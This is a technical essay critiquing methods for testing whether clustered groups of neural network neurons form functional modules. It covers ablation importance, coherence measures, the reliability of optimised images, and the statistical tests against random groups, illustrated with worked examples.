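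Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that it has one. In their account, some later neurons constantly counteract a component, and this effect disappears when the component is removed, without anything new switching on.

Two small cases show why ordinary ablation cannot settle this. In the first, a group adds 5 to the car score and a later neuron subtracts 40% of whatever the group adds, so the net contribution is 3 and removing the group lowers the score by 3. In the second, the group adds 5 and a backup neuron adds 2 only when the group is silent, so removing the group lowers the score from 5 to 2, also a fall of 3. The results differ only if the researcher turns the group down instead of off. At half strength, the first pair contributes 2.5 − 1 = 1.5, half of its original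 3, while the second contributes 2.5 because the backup neuron is still inactive.

Ahmad and colleagues turned components down in this way in four language models that judged whether statements were true. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those opposed the component under study. The responses were close to linear, and lines fitted at three strengths predicted the responses at strengths in between fairly well, with R² values of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. This is good evidence for standing opposition in these cases, and the team found the same pattern in seven attention heads of GPT-2-small. But they chose the 81 components whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so it remains unclear whether the same account covers self-repair in general text, where Rushing and Nanda found much variation.

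With standing opposition, a fall of 3 measures the group's importance correctly, because the group and its opponent together contributed only 3. With a backup, the group was contributing 5 in the intact network, so a fall of 3 understates its contribution.

Image classifiers may compensate less than language models do, or in other ways. Like language models, ResNets add each block's output to a running total, and McGrath and colleagues cite an experiment by Veit and colleagues (2016) in which the layers of ResNets often did not depend on one another. The VGG networks that Hod and colleagues tested have no running total, so a later layer can compensate only with information that has passed through every layer in between.

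### Why importances do not add up

Ablating single neurons is simple, but adding up their importances doesn't give the importance of a group when the neurons back each other up, as with the interchangeable wheel groups. For example, removing either of two backup neurons alone might not lower performance at all, while removing both lowers it by 20 points.

Adding up the importances of a group's parts can also overstate the importance of the whole group, as with the two halves of a wheel group. If a sub-task worth 20 points needs all eight of its neurons, removing any one of them loses all 20 points, so their single importances add up to 160, while removing all eight together loses only 20.

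Ahmad and colleagues observed the first pattern in real models. In three of their four models, two neurons carried much of the signal for true or false. Slightly disturbing both neurons changed the behaviour of later neurons by more than the sum of the changes from disturbing each alone. When only one was disturbed, the other still carried part of the signal.

However, a joint effect larger than the sum of the individual effects does not prove that neurons are backups for each other. In the car and cat network, removing only A lowers the car score for side views from 3 to 1.5, which still beats the cat score of 1. It also lowers the car score for cats beside bicycles from 4 to 2, which corrects those labels. Accuracy rises to 100%, so A has an importance of −5 points. B also has an importance of −5, but the pair has an importance of 25. The neurons' contributions to the car score add up exactly,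 but their effects on accuracy don't, because a label changes only when one score overtakes the other. The result would be the same if B had the same activations but detected door handles instead of wheels. A researcher who suspects redundancy should look at scores or loss as well as accuracy.

Testing every combination is an impractical way to avoid these problems, since even a group of eight neurons has 255 non-empty subsets. Testing pairs of candidate groups is more realistic. A network with 13 layers and 16 groups in each has 1,560 pairs within the same layer, and ablating each pair would reveal any two groups in a layer that can substitute for each other. Three interchangeable groups would still go undetected, because removing any two leaves the third in place.

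## Coherence: whether a group's neurons go with the same feature

Hod and colleagues measure coherence in three ways, whereas importance has a single formula. They use the visualisation score to test whether a group's neurons share an input feature, such as a wheel. They use class-wise range and output entropy to test whether the group favours one or a few of the network's output classes, such as "car".

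### Input features and output classes

A group of neurons can share an input feature without favouring any class. Hod and colleagues devised a task that makes this easy to see. They placed two handwritten digits side by side in one image and trained multilayer perceptrons to output the last digit of the sum, so 7 and 8 give 5. They then clustered the neurons in the first layer and drew a picture of each cluster from the correlations between its neurons' activations and the pixels. Almost every cluster responded mainly to one half of the image. Judged by eye, random groups of the same size showed less of a preference.

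Reading the left digit is a clear sub-task, but it doesn't favour any answer. If the left digit is 7, the sum can still end in any digit from 0 to 9, depending on the right digit. Removing the group that reads the left digit should therefore damage all ten classes about equally, and a test for a shared class would probably miss the group. Wheel detection is a milder case, since a wheel rules out cats and dogs but doesn't distinguish cars from buses. This may partly explain why the groups that Hod and colleagues tested in image classifiers often stood out on the visualisation score but rarely on the class-based measures.

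### Class-wise range

For each class i, Hod and colleagues calculate how far accuracy on that class falls when they ablate the group c:

$$\Delta(c, i) = \text{Acc}(\theta, \text{test}_i) - \text{Acc}(\mathcal{M}(\theta, c), \text{test}_i)$$

Here test_i is the set of test images that belong to class i, and the other symbols mean the same as in the formula for importance. The class-wise range is the largest fall minus the smallest:

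$$\text{Range}(c) = \max_i \Delta(c, i) - \min_i \Delta(c, i)$$

In the car and cat network from the previous section, ablating the two wheel neurons lowers accuracy on cars from 100% to 33.3%, a fall of 66.7 points. Accuracy on cats rises from 90.9% to 100%, which counts as a fall of −9.1 points. The range is therefore 75.8 points, about three times the group's importance of 25 points.

A large range suggests that the network relies on the group more for some classes than for others. But the range also tends to grow with the overall damage. The invented figures below are for a network that correctly labels 95% of the images in each of four classes.

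| Group | Fall for cars, buses, cats and dogs | Average fall | Range | Range divided by average fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for every class | 24, 20, 18, 22 | 21 | 6 | 0.3 |
| Needed only for cars | 5, 0, 0, 0 | 1.25 | 5 | 4 |
| Detects wheels | 20, 16, 1, 0 | 9.25 | 20 | 2.2 |
| Without it, the network always answers "bus" | 95, −5, 95, 95 | 70 | 100 | 1.4 |

The group that every class needs has a larger range than the group that only cars need, because removing the first does much more damage. The last group has the largest range, although it may do nothing specific to buses. It could set the scale of all activations, since a network with badly distorted activations may well give every image the same label.

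Dividing the range by the average fall puts the car group first and the general-purpose group last, which is the right order. The ratio is unreliable when the average is close to zero, which happens when removing a group helps some classes about as much as it harms others. A researcher would do better to look at the fall for each class than at either summary.

Even a random group usually has a range above zero, because some classes are more fragile than others. Meyes and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, repeatedly ablated random sets of units in small convolutional networks. In the network trained on handwritten digits, accuracy fell most for sevens and least for threes, although the two classes were equally well separated in the data. They suggest that the network may use more of its capacity for sevens, or represent threes more redundantly. Chance also widens the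 range. If a class has 50 test images, one changed prediction moves its accuracy by 2 points, and the largest and smallest falls become more extreme as the number of classes grows. Comparing a group with random groups from the same layer accounts for both effects.

That comparison fails when groups are redundant. If a network has two interchangeable wheel groups, each has a class-wise range of zero, although both are coherent. Class-wise range is measured by ablation, so it misses redundant groups just as importance does.

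### Visualisation score

The visualisation score requires no ablation. Hod and colleagues use an optimisation algorithm to create an image that excites the whole group as strongly as possible, then record how strongly it does so:

$$\text{Score}(c) = \sum_{j \in c} |a_j(x_c)|$$

Here x_c is the optimised image and a_j is the activation of neuron j before the ReLU. The algorithm adjusts the image's pixels over 100 steps to increase the total. The software also randomly shifts and rescales the image during these steps, which favours patterns that still excite the group after small changes. For a channel in a convolutional network, the activation is the sum of absolute values over all positions in the image.

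Neurons that respond to similar features should be easy to excite together. If all eight neurons in a group respond to wheels, an image full of wheels will excite all of them. But if four respond to wheels and four to fur, the image has to fit both patterns into the same pixels, and neither half of the group will reach its maximum.

However, a group of unrelated neurons can get a high score if each neuron responds strongly. Suppose each neuron multiplies the pixels by its weights and adds the results, and the image, treated as a vector, has length 1. A neuron's maximum activation is then the length of its weight vector. Two identical neurons with weight vectors of length 1 can both reach 1 on the same image, for a score of 2. Two neurons with perpendicular weight vectors of length 10 respond to unrelated patterns. The best image for them is an equal mixture of both patterns. Each neuron then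 reaches 10/√2, or about 7.07, for a score of about 14.1, roughly seven times that of the identical pair.

One remedy would be to divide the score by the sum of the neurons' separate maximums. The identical pair would get 2/2 = 1, and the unrelated pair 14.1/20 = 0.71. Eight equally strong neurons with perpendicular weights would get 1/√8, or 0.35. Real networks are not linear, so a researcher would have to find each neuron's maximum by optimising an image for it, but only once, since the same maximums could be used for all the random groups from that layer. Without such a correction, a clustering method that tends to put strongly responding neurons together would appear to find coherent groups.

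In convolutional networks, summing activations over positions creates a similar problem. A channel that detects a texture might have an activation of 2 at each of 100 positions, for a total of 200, while a channel that detects a whole car might have an activation of 20 at one position and zero elsewhere. The texture channel contributes ten times as much to the score, though neither channel is more coherent with its neighbours.

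Hod and colleagues use absolute values so that opposed neurons count as coherent. If one neuron has an activation of 8 when a wheel appears and another has −8, the pair scores 16, the same as if both had activations of 8. In their pictures of the side-by-side digits, they also flipped the signs of opposed neurons before averaging so that the neurons would not cancel out.

This choice is reasonable, but it makes the score harder to interpret. The ReLU turns −8 into zero, so the next layer receives nothing from the second neuron while the wheel is there. That zero may be informative, but it may also mean only that the neuron detects something else. For example, a fur detector could have strong negative weights for hard, shiny surfaces because these rarely occur on animals. An image of wheels would drive it far below zero, and it would then raise the score of a wheel group. The score cannot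 distinguish a group with one function from a group with two functions whose features tend to exclude each other.

### Output entropy

The same optimised image provides the third measure. Hod and colleagues run the network on it and look at the probabilities p_k that the network assigns to the classes. The entropy of these probabilities is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Entropy is low when the network puts most of its probability on one class and high when it spreads probability over many classes, so low entropy indicates coherence. With four classes and natural logarithms, entropy is 0 if the network gives "car" a probability of 1, 0.69 if it splits the probability evenly between "car" and "bus", and 1.39 if it gives all four classes the same probability. A coherent group of wheel-detecting neurons might therefore have an entropy of about 0.69, compared with nearly 0 for a group that detects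 only cars.

The entropy is computed from the network's output, not from the group's own activations as the visualisation score is. An image optimised for eight neurons also excites many others, and all of them can influence the output. The entropy may therefore be low because of a pattern that the group's neurons do not respond to.

Very strong activations can also produce low entropy by themselves. A network turns its class scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends on the differences between the scores. With only two classes, if "car" scores 2 and "bus" scores 1, the probabilities are 73% and 27% and the entropy is 0.58. If an extreme image makes both scores ten times as large, "car" gets more than 99.99% and the entropy falls to about 0.0005. The ratio between the scores is unchanged, but the group now looks almost perfectly coherent with one class.

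### How reliable optimised images are

The visualisation score and output entropy both depend on an artificial image. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) examined how well such images explain how neurons respond to ordinary photographs.

They started by showing that someone with access to a network can make these images show anything. In one example, they built a neuron that responded to feathers in photographs but looked like a donut detector when a researcher optimised an image for it. They trained a small classifier to distinguish photographs from optimised images, which is easy because optimisation starts from random noise. They then used the classifier to make the neuron copy a real feather detector for photographs and a donut detector otherwise. Doing this for the whole last layer of the image classifier Inception-V1 reduced the network's accuracy only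 from 69.1% to 68.7%.

Their other method needed no classifier. Optimised images usually excite neurons far more than photographs do, so Geirhos and colleagues added a component that stays at zero unless the activation is higher than photographs can make it. All 512 neurons in one layer of a ResNet-50 then produced nearly the same optimised image, while the network's accuracy did not change. Because one image strongly excites every neuron in such a layer, any group of them would presumably get a high visualisation score, however its neurons responded to photographs.

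Geirhos and colleagues also found a gap between optimised images and photographs in an ordinary Inception-V1 that nobody had sabotaged. For each class, they optimised an image for the corresponding output neuron and compared the activations it caused in every layer with those caused by photographs of that class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The score was close to 0 in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Before that rise, an optimised "cat" image caused activations about as different from those for cat photographs as photographs of pizzas or airplanes did.

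Geirhos and colleagues argue that this problem has no general solution as long as researchers rely on the image that activates a neuron most. Suppose we know which images give a neuron its highest and lowest activations, and that these activations are 10 and 0. If we guess 5 for every other image, we can never be wrong by more than 5. They prove that, for neural networks in general, no method using the same information can guarantee a smaller error, or even guarantee a correct answer to whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. These are worst-case results, so they leave open how often optimised images mislead people about real neurons. But they do rule out trusting the images without further knowledge of the network.

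The visualisation score avoids errors from people misjudging what an image shows, but it still relies on the assumption that neurons that respond together to an optimised image also respond together to photographs. That assumption may be especially doubtful for the images Hod and colleagues used, because they optimised the pixels directly, without regularisation, the extra constraints that other researchers use to make the results look more natural.

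Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimised images to explore a network, not to confirm claims about it, and always combining them with other evidence, such as real images that excite the same neurons. Using the visualisation score to choose groups to study by hand fits this advice, because it is exploration. The score is a weaker basis for testing whether clustering finds more coherent groups than chance, which is closer to confirmation.

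Measuring how strongly a group's neurons correlate with one another on photographs would test coherence for groups that come from clustering the network's weights. For groups that come from clustering activations, the test would be almost circular, because Hod and colleagues grouped those neurons by how correlated their activations were. The visualisation score may have a milder version of the same problem, since neurons that are correlated on photographs are probably easier to excite together with an artificial image.

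### Selectivity and the effects of ablation

If coherence and importance are both signs of a functional module, one might expect them to agree. The closest evidence comes mostly from studies of single neurons that compare selectivity with the effect of ablation. A neuron is selective if it responds much more to one class than to others. Selectivity differs from coherence, since eight neurons that each prefer a different class are all selective but have little in common. But both depend on what excites neurons, so these studies help show whether what excites a neuron predicts the effect of removing it.

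Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, use the following index of class selectivity:

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max} + \epsilon}$$

where μ_max is the neuron's average activation for the class that excites it most, μ_−max is its average activation for all the other classes, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A neuron that responds only to cars has an index of 1. A wheel detector that averages 6 for cars, 6 for buses and 0 for cats and dogs has an average of 2 for the other three classes, so its index is (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. The index is lower even though the neuron separates vehicles from animals perfectly.

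Earlier ablation studies had reached conflicting conclusions about such neurons, as Leavitt and Morcos recount. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues found that networks with more selective neurons did no better on new images, and sometimes did worse. Amjad and colleagues confirmed this when they ablated neurons one at a time, but selectivity seemed beneficial when they ablated increasing numbers of neurons together. Redundancy may explain the difference. Zhou and colleagues found that ablating class-selective neurons reduced accuracy on particular classes, though not always on the classes those neurons preferred. Accuracy on other classes often rose enough to leave overall accuracy unchanged. Neurons like these would have a large class-wise range but no importance.

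Leavitt and Morcos point out that ablation shows only how losing a neuron affects a trained network, not whether the network needed to learn selective neurons in the first place. So they trained networks with an added term in the objective that raised or lowered the average selectivity of all neurons outside the output layer. Lowering selectivity improved the accuracy of a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, by more than 2%. A ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, another such set, was just as accurate with selectivity 2.5 times lower, and lost only about 2% accuracy when selectivity was close to zero. Raising selectivity reduced accuracy in every network they tried.

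Leavitt and Morcos tested whether the networks had merely moved their class selectivity from single neurons to combinations of neurons, and found that it had fallen in combinations as well. Networks can evidently do well with little class selectivity before the output layer, so a group's lack of class selectivity is poor evidence that it does nothing useful. These results do not extend to input features, however. Leavitt and Morcos cite Ukita (2018), who found that ablating neurons that strongly preferred edges at a certain angle did more damage than ablating neurons with a weaker preference.

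Meyes and colleagues made a more direct comparison. For each unit, they calculated the same selectivity index and a parallel index of how far ablating the unit affected one class more than the rest. They then arranged the units on a map, with similarly active units close together, and coloured the map according to each measure. The units that were most selective for a class were not necessarily those that responded to it most strongly, and neither selectivity nor response strength matched the effects of ablation. They conclude that neither activation nor the effect of ablation is enough to establish a unit's role. But comparing coloured maps doesn't show how much the measures disagree.

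Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, ranked the channels of a VGG-16 network by four standard measures of face selectivity and compared each ranking with one based on ablation. The network was trained to recognise both faces and objects. It should have been a favourable case, because it was already known to contain channels whose removal specifically harms face recognition. In the last convolutional layer, the best match was a simple index of how much more a channel responds to faces than to other things, but its correlation with the ablation ranking was only −0.29. The negative sign probably means that rank 1 stands for the strongest effect. The other three measures gave rankings similar to one another, but different from those given by ablation and the simple index.

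The number of neurons counted as selective also depended on the measure. When Lado and Dobs looked at single positions within channels, up to 20% were face-selective by the simple index, compared with at most 3% by the others. When they looked at whole channels, a different measure gave the highest figure, up to 35%. Coherence has the same problem, since switching from the visualisation score to class-wise range may change which groups look promising.

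Lado and Dobs also selected 96 channels with each measure and trained a simple classifier to identify 100 people from those channels' activations. The classifier did about equally well whichever measure they used. All the measures may find channels that carry useful information about faces, but without a comparison with 96 random channels, it is hard to know whether the selected channels carry more of it than others. Even if they do, a classifier can use information that the network itself ignores, whereas ablation affects only what the network uses.

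A more general reason to expect disagreement is that what excites a neuron depends on the weights leading into it, while the effect of removing it depends on the weights leading out of it. *Clustering units in neural networks* calls these the upstream and downstream sides of a neuron's function. Two neurons can have nearly identical incoming weights but very different outgoing weights, and two neurons that respond to unrelated features can both be crucial to the same decision.

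Hod and colleagues also derived importance and coherence from different conditions. Real networks may satisfy one set of conditions much better than the other, so a weak correlation between the two proxies does not show that either is wrong.

Agreement between importance and class-wise range can also be misleading, because both come from the same ablated network. A group whose removal changes no labels scores zero on both, and a group whose removal badly damages the network will often score high on both. A high class-wise range therefore adds little to the evidence from high importance unless the damage is clearly concentrated in a few classes. The visualisation score and output entropy involve no ablation, so agreement between either of them and importance is more informative.

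## Comparing a group with random groups of neurons

None of these scores means much by itself, because the group's size and layer also affect the result. If ablating a group of 40 neurons lowers accuracy by 4 percentage points and ablating a group of 5 lowers it by 1, the larger drop may occur only because more of the network is missing. The visualisation score depends on group size more directly, since it is a sum over the group's neurons. The size of the layer matters too. Removing 8 channels from a layer of 64 takes away an eighth of that layer's signal, but removing 8 from a layer of 512 takes away a sixty-fourth.

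Hod and colleagues compare each candidate group only with random groups of neurons of the same size from the same layer. They skip groups with a single neuron. They also skip groups that contain a whole layer, because the layer has no other group of that size.

This comparison works better for small groups than for large ones. In a layer of 64 neurons, a random group of eight shares an average of one neuron with a candidate group of eight, but a random group of 40 shares an average of 25 with a candidate group of 40. If that large candidate group does something special, most of the random groups contain much of it and will look important as well.

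### From scores to ranks

For each candidate group, Hod and colleagues draw 19 random groups, measure all 20 in the same way and rank them. Rank 1 goes to the group that looks most like a module, which means the largest fall in accuracy, the largest class-wise range, the highest visualisation score or the lowest output entropy. They then turn the rank r into a centred percentile:

$$p = \frac{r - 0.5}{20}$$

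A group that ranks first gets a value of 0.025, and one that ranks last gets 0.975. Using ranks makes groups from different layers comparable. For example, a fall of 1 point can rank first in a layer where random groups have almost no effect, as can a fall of 20 points in a fragile layer.

If the candidate groups are no different from random ones, each is equally likely to get any rank from 1 to 20. In a network with 200 candidate groups, about ten should rank first by chance. The study tests whether the ranks are better than chance would produce.

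### The Fisher statistic

The Fisher statistic is the mean of the negative logarithms of the percentiles of all n candidate groups in a network:

$$F = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

The logarithm gives most of the weight to the top ranks. First place contributes 3.69, second place 2.59, tenth place 0.74 and last place 0.03. The statistic is therefore at most 3.69, and reaches that value only if every candidate group ranks ahead of all its random groups.

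When there is no difference, we can find the expected value by averaging over the 20 equally likely ranks:

$$-\frac{1}{20}\sum_{r=1}^{20}\ln\frac{r-0.5}{20} \approx 0.98$$

If percentiles could take any value between 0 and 1, the average would be exactly 1. It is slightly lower here because the smallest possible percentile is 0.025, and smaller ones would have the largest logarithms.

Fisher's method converts F into a p value. If a percentile p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, then −2 ln p follows a chi-squared distribution with 2 degrees of freedom, and the sum of n independent values of this kind follows one with 2n degrees of freedom. The test compares 2nF with that second distribution to find the probability of getting a total at least as large by chance.

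Suppose a network has ten candidate groups, with ranks 1, 1, 1, 2, 10, 15, 18, 19, 20 and 20.

| Rank | Groups | Centred percentile | −ln p for each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.025 | 3.69 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.075 | 2.59 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.475 | 0.74 |
| 15 | 1 | 0.725 | 0.32 |
| 18 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.13 |
| 19 | 1 | 0.925 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.975 | 0.03 |

The logarithms add up to 14.99, so F is about 1.50. Comparing 2nF, or 29.97, with a chi-squared distribution with 20 degrees of freedom gives a p value of about 0.07. With twenty groups in the same proportions, F would still be 1.50, but the p value would be about 0.02. F measures how strongly the ranks are skewed towards the top, while the p value also depends on the number of groups.

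The typical group in this example does worse than a random one, since the median rank is 12.5 and the middle of the scale is 10.5. But the three ranks of 1 and one rank of 2 raise the statistic far more than the five poor ranks can lower it.

In a large network, a small minority of groups can make the result statistically significant. If 11 of 200 candidate groups always came first and the other 189 behaved exactly like random groups, F would average only 1.13, but the p value would be about 0.035.

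### Several networks and many tests

Hod and colleagues trained five copies of each of their smaller networks, so they had five p values for every combination of network design, clustering method and measure. They take the mean of the five and work out how often five p values would have a mean that low by luck. The mean of n independent, uniformly distributed numbers follows a Bates distribution, for which

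$$P(\text{mean} \le x) = \sum_{0 \le k \le nx} \frac{(-1)^k\,(nx-k)^n}{k!\,(n-k)!}$$

The formula in a footnote of the paper raises nx − k to the power n − 1 instead of n. This must be a misprint, because with n = 5 the printed formula gives a probability of 0 that the mean is at most 1, when that probability should be 1.

Suppose the five networks have p values of 0.20, 0.20, 0.24, 0.26 and 0.30. None of these is significant on its own, but their mean is 0.24, for which the Bates formula gives a combined p value of 0.021. This is below the study's eventual threshold of 0.025, which corresponds to a mean p value of just under 0.25. Combining the values this way is sound, because five independent networks with results in the same direction are better evidence than one. But a result that is significant for a network design may not be convincing in any single network of that design.

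The team chose this method because a single very low p value has less influence on a mean than on a sum of logarithms. If one network had a p value of 0.0001 and the other four had 0.5, the combined p value would be 0.225 with the Bates method. It would be about 0.008 with Fisher's method, even though four of the five networks gave no evidence of an effect.

For its largest networks, the team used one pretrained copy of each, so there was nothing to combine.

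The last step allows for the number of tests. Out of 80 tests on networks without any modules, about four would have p values below 0.05. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the m p values from smallest to largest and finds the largest j for which

$$p_j \le \frac{j\alpha}{m}$$

The procedure counts the largest p value at or below its limit, and all smaller ones, as significant. With four p values of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.2 and an α of 0.05, the limits are 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05, so the first three pass. This keeps the expected share of false positives among the significant results at or below α. The study's main results contain 80 p values, and the 40th smallest is 0.025, exactly at its limit of 40 × 0.05/80. This is consistent with an average of up to two false positives among the 40 significant results.

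Hod and colleagues note that the procedure assumes all the experiments are independent, but theirs are not. Importance and class-wise range come from the same ablated networks, the visualisation score and output entropy come from the same images, and the four clustering methods divide up the same neurons. The procedure usually works well when tests are positively correlated, so I don't expect the dependence to overturn the strongest results, but it matters for p values close to 0.025.

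### The effect measure

The Fisher statistic ignores how large the differences are. A group that lowers accuracy by 3.1 points when the best random group lowers it by 3.0 gets the same rank as one that lowers it by 30. For the size of the difference, Hod and colleagues calculate

$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{2x_i}{x_i+\mu_i}$$

where x is the candidate group's score and μ is the mean score of its random groups. If x equals μ, the term is 1. If x is 50% higher, it is 1.2. The team avoided the simpler ratio x/μ because μ can be zero. If removing a group improves accuracy, they replace its negative score with zero, so each term lies between 0 and 2.

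To continue the example, suppose the random groups lower accuracy by 2 points on average. The four top-ranked candidate groups lower it by 3 points, the group at rank 10 by 2, and the other five by 1. Their terms are 1.2, 1 and 0.67 respectively. The effect measure is the mean over all ten groups, 0.91, which is below 1 even though the Fisher statistic is well above 0.98.

When this happens, Hod and colleagues conclude that the clustering found some specialised groups even though the typical group is not specialised, and they count it as a positive result. The 2022 revision adds that the pattern fits a distribution of percentiles with many groups at the top, or at both ends. Their conclusion may be right, but two other explanations are possible.

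Clustering may simply sort neurons by how much the network depends on them. For example, in a layer of 16 neurons, removing any one of eight strong neurons might lower accuracy by 1 point, while removing any of the other eight doesn't lower it at all. If a clustering algorithm separates the strong neurons from the weak ones, removing the strong group lowers accuracy by 8 points and removing the weak group by 0, compared with 4 for an average random group. The two groups then rank 1 and 20, with a Fisher statistic of 1.86 and an effect measure of 0.67, even though the eight strong neurons might have unrelated functions.

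The effect measure is also biased downwards, because a score above μ raises it less than a score equally far below μ lowers it. If μ is 2, for example, scores of 3 and 1 give effect measures of 1.2 and 0.67, which average 0.93. Even groups chosen at random would therefore tend to score below 1. The bias is severe when most groups do no damage and a few do a lot. If nine out of ten random groups have no effect and the tenth lowers accuracy by 10 points, μ is 1, and candidate groups with the same distribution would have an effect measure of 0.18. An effect measure below 1 is poor evidence that candidate groups are less important than random ones. For output entropy, where values below 1 count as coherent, the bias makes a finding of coherence more likely, though it should be small if the entropies are all similar.

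A researcher could remove this bias by also calculating the effect measure for each random group, as if it were the candidate, and reporting the difference.

### Evidence about a whole partition

Comparing a group with only 19 random groups does little to help a researcher choose which groups to study by hand. With B random draws, the smallest possible p value is 1/(B + 1), a limit that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives for a similar test. With 19 draws that is 0.05, however much the group stands out. The centred percentile of 0.025 for first place overstates the result, since a random group has a 1 in 20 chance of coming first.

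Suppose 21 of 200 candidate groups come first, when luck would produce about ten. This is good evidence that the clustering method finds something, but roughly half of the 21 probably came first by luck, and a researcher can't tell which from their ranks. Establishing a single group at the 0.05 level after a correction for 200 tests would require a p value of 0.05/200, or 0.00025, and therefore at least 3,999 random groups for each candidate. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure requires fewer. If 20 of the 200 groups beat all their random groups, 199 draws for each would be enough, because each of the 20 would have a p value of 1/200, which meets the procedure's threshold of 20 × 0.05/200, or 0.005. That would take 39,800 ablations instead of 3,800, which is feasible for a small network.

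The test for the partition has its own weakness, because Fisher's method assumes that the percentiles are independent. Groups from one partition never share a neuron, so the more important neurons one group in a layer contains, the fewer are left for the others. This tends to make the Fisher statistic vary less than the chi-squared distribution predicts, which makes the test conservative. But the percentiles of groups in different layers may be positively correlated if the groups come from one network-wide cluster and feed one another. The statistic then varies more, and the p values are too small. It's hard to say which effect is stronger.

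Shuffling whole partitions would deal with the competition between groups in a layer. A researcher would randomly reassign the neurons within each layer 19 times, keeping the group sizes the same. Each shuffled partition has its own Fisher statistic, and the real partition's statistic has to be more extreme than all 19. This takes no more ablations than the original procedure, because every candidate group still has 19 random counterparts. With more shuffles, the p value for the partition could go below 0.05.

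### A group can beat random groups without being a module

In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) found sets of neurons that harm a language model's performance far more when switched off than random sets do. They gave models four prompts, on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and a multilingual task, and looked for neurons that were among the most active on all four. Switching off 90 of these "keystone neurons" in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, or 0.0072% of the total, reduced the model's score to zero on all four benchmarks. Switching off 90 random neurons lowered its score on the general-knowledge test MMLU only from 71.3% to 70.6%.

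Ji and colleagues also ruled out several simple explanations. Disabling random neurons from any one type of weight matrix did little damage, and disabling neurons with large weights or much larger random sets did not reproduce the collapse. Yet the keystone neurons are poor candidates for a functional module. They are strongly active on every kind of task, with little variation, and nobody has named a sub-task that they perform. They resemble the scale-setting group described earlier, but mean ablation of that group would do little damage, whereas replacing the keystone neurons' activations with their averages still reduced every score to zero.

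The same experiments show that relying on a single random set is risky, because a few random sets may do severe damage even if most are harmless. In Qwen3-8B, a random set of 126 neurons left the MMLU score unchanged but lowered the score on a mathematics test from 94.2% to 63.8%.

Wilam (2026) faced this problem in *Calibrated concept profiles*, which used 200 random sets for each comparison. He looked for neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for programming, that respond to particular elements of Python, such as a "for" loop. For each of 16 elements, he zeroed the 5% of neurons with the strongest responses and measured the model's loss where Python's grammar fixes the next token. By the end of the main training run, this raised the loss by a median of 0.40 more than zeroing an average random set. The damage from random sets had a long tail, and a few extreme sets can inflate the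 standard deviation. Wilam therefore didn't measure the difference in standard deviations, but counted the elements whose neurons did more damage than the random average. He found 14 of 16, a count that chance would match or exceed about 0.2% of the time. As in the test by Hod and colleagues, the result supports the method of choosing neurons more than any one set of them.

### Stricter controls

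A control tests whether something other than a shared function could explain a group's high score. Matching the random groups on size and layer tests only those two explanations.

| Control | Explanation it rules out | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random groups of the same size and layer | The group is large, or its layer is fragile | Its neurons are individually strong |
| Random groups with similar weights or activations | Its neurons are individually strong | Its neurons act in the same direction, so removing them together takes away more signal |
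| Random groups that carry the same total signal | Removing the group takes away more signal | The signal is useful to many sub-tasks |
| The same analysis of an untrained network | The method produces such scores in any network of that design | Training created the pattern, but the pattern has no comprehensible function |
| Repeated clustering | The group is an accident of one run | The same stable group has several functions |

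#### Groups of similar strength

One way to match strength is to sort the neurons into bins. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) did this with single weights, to test whether removing 1,000 targeted weights had a different effect from removing random ones. The experimenters divided each weight matrix into ten bins by absolute size, then picked as many random weights from each bin as the bin had targeted ones. The random set therefore had the same number of weights as the targeted set, in the same matrices and of about the same sizes.

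A researcher could do the same for groups of neurons, binning them by the length of each neuron's weight vector. But with ten bins, a layer of 64 neurons has only six or seven in each. If a candidate group contains five of the six neurons in the top bin, only one is left to draw for a random group. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) studies an extreme case, a channel whose activation is far larger than all the others. Almost every property the study measures varies with size, so comparing that channel with a random one would confuse the effect of its size with its other differences. The study instead fits the relationship between size and the property of interest across channels and tests whether the massive one lies above the fitted line. This still requires other channels of comparable size, because otherwise the line extends into a range with no data.

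The comparison also depends on which kind of strength a researcher matches. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) examined an attention head in the language model Gemma 4 31B. Ablating it did 2.8 times as much damage as ablating control heads with similar activations, but only 1.2 times as much as ablating heads with output weights of similar size. Most of the head's apparent importance therefore came from how strongly it wrote to the rest of the network. A researcher measuring importance should at least match outgoing weights. Incoming weights matter more for the visualisation score, which depends on what excites a neuron.

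*Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) tests whether weight size predicts damage. It ranks neurons by weight size, ablates them one at a time and counts how many of the most damaging ones also have the largest weights. If weight size and damage were unrelated, the 10% of neurons with the largest weights would contain about 10% of the most damaging ones. In a layer where they are unrelated, matching random groups on weight size would achieve little.

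Some effects remain after matching. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into simpler components, to study features tied to a single token. Removing such a feature from Gemma-2-2B damaged the model's output more than removing other features with similar activations. The study then split the comparisons into quarters by activation size. The effect size was 0.27 to 0.43 in the weakest quarter and 0.69 to 0.83 in the strongest, on a scale that ends at 1. Large activations alone should not have produced a difference within the weakest quarter.

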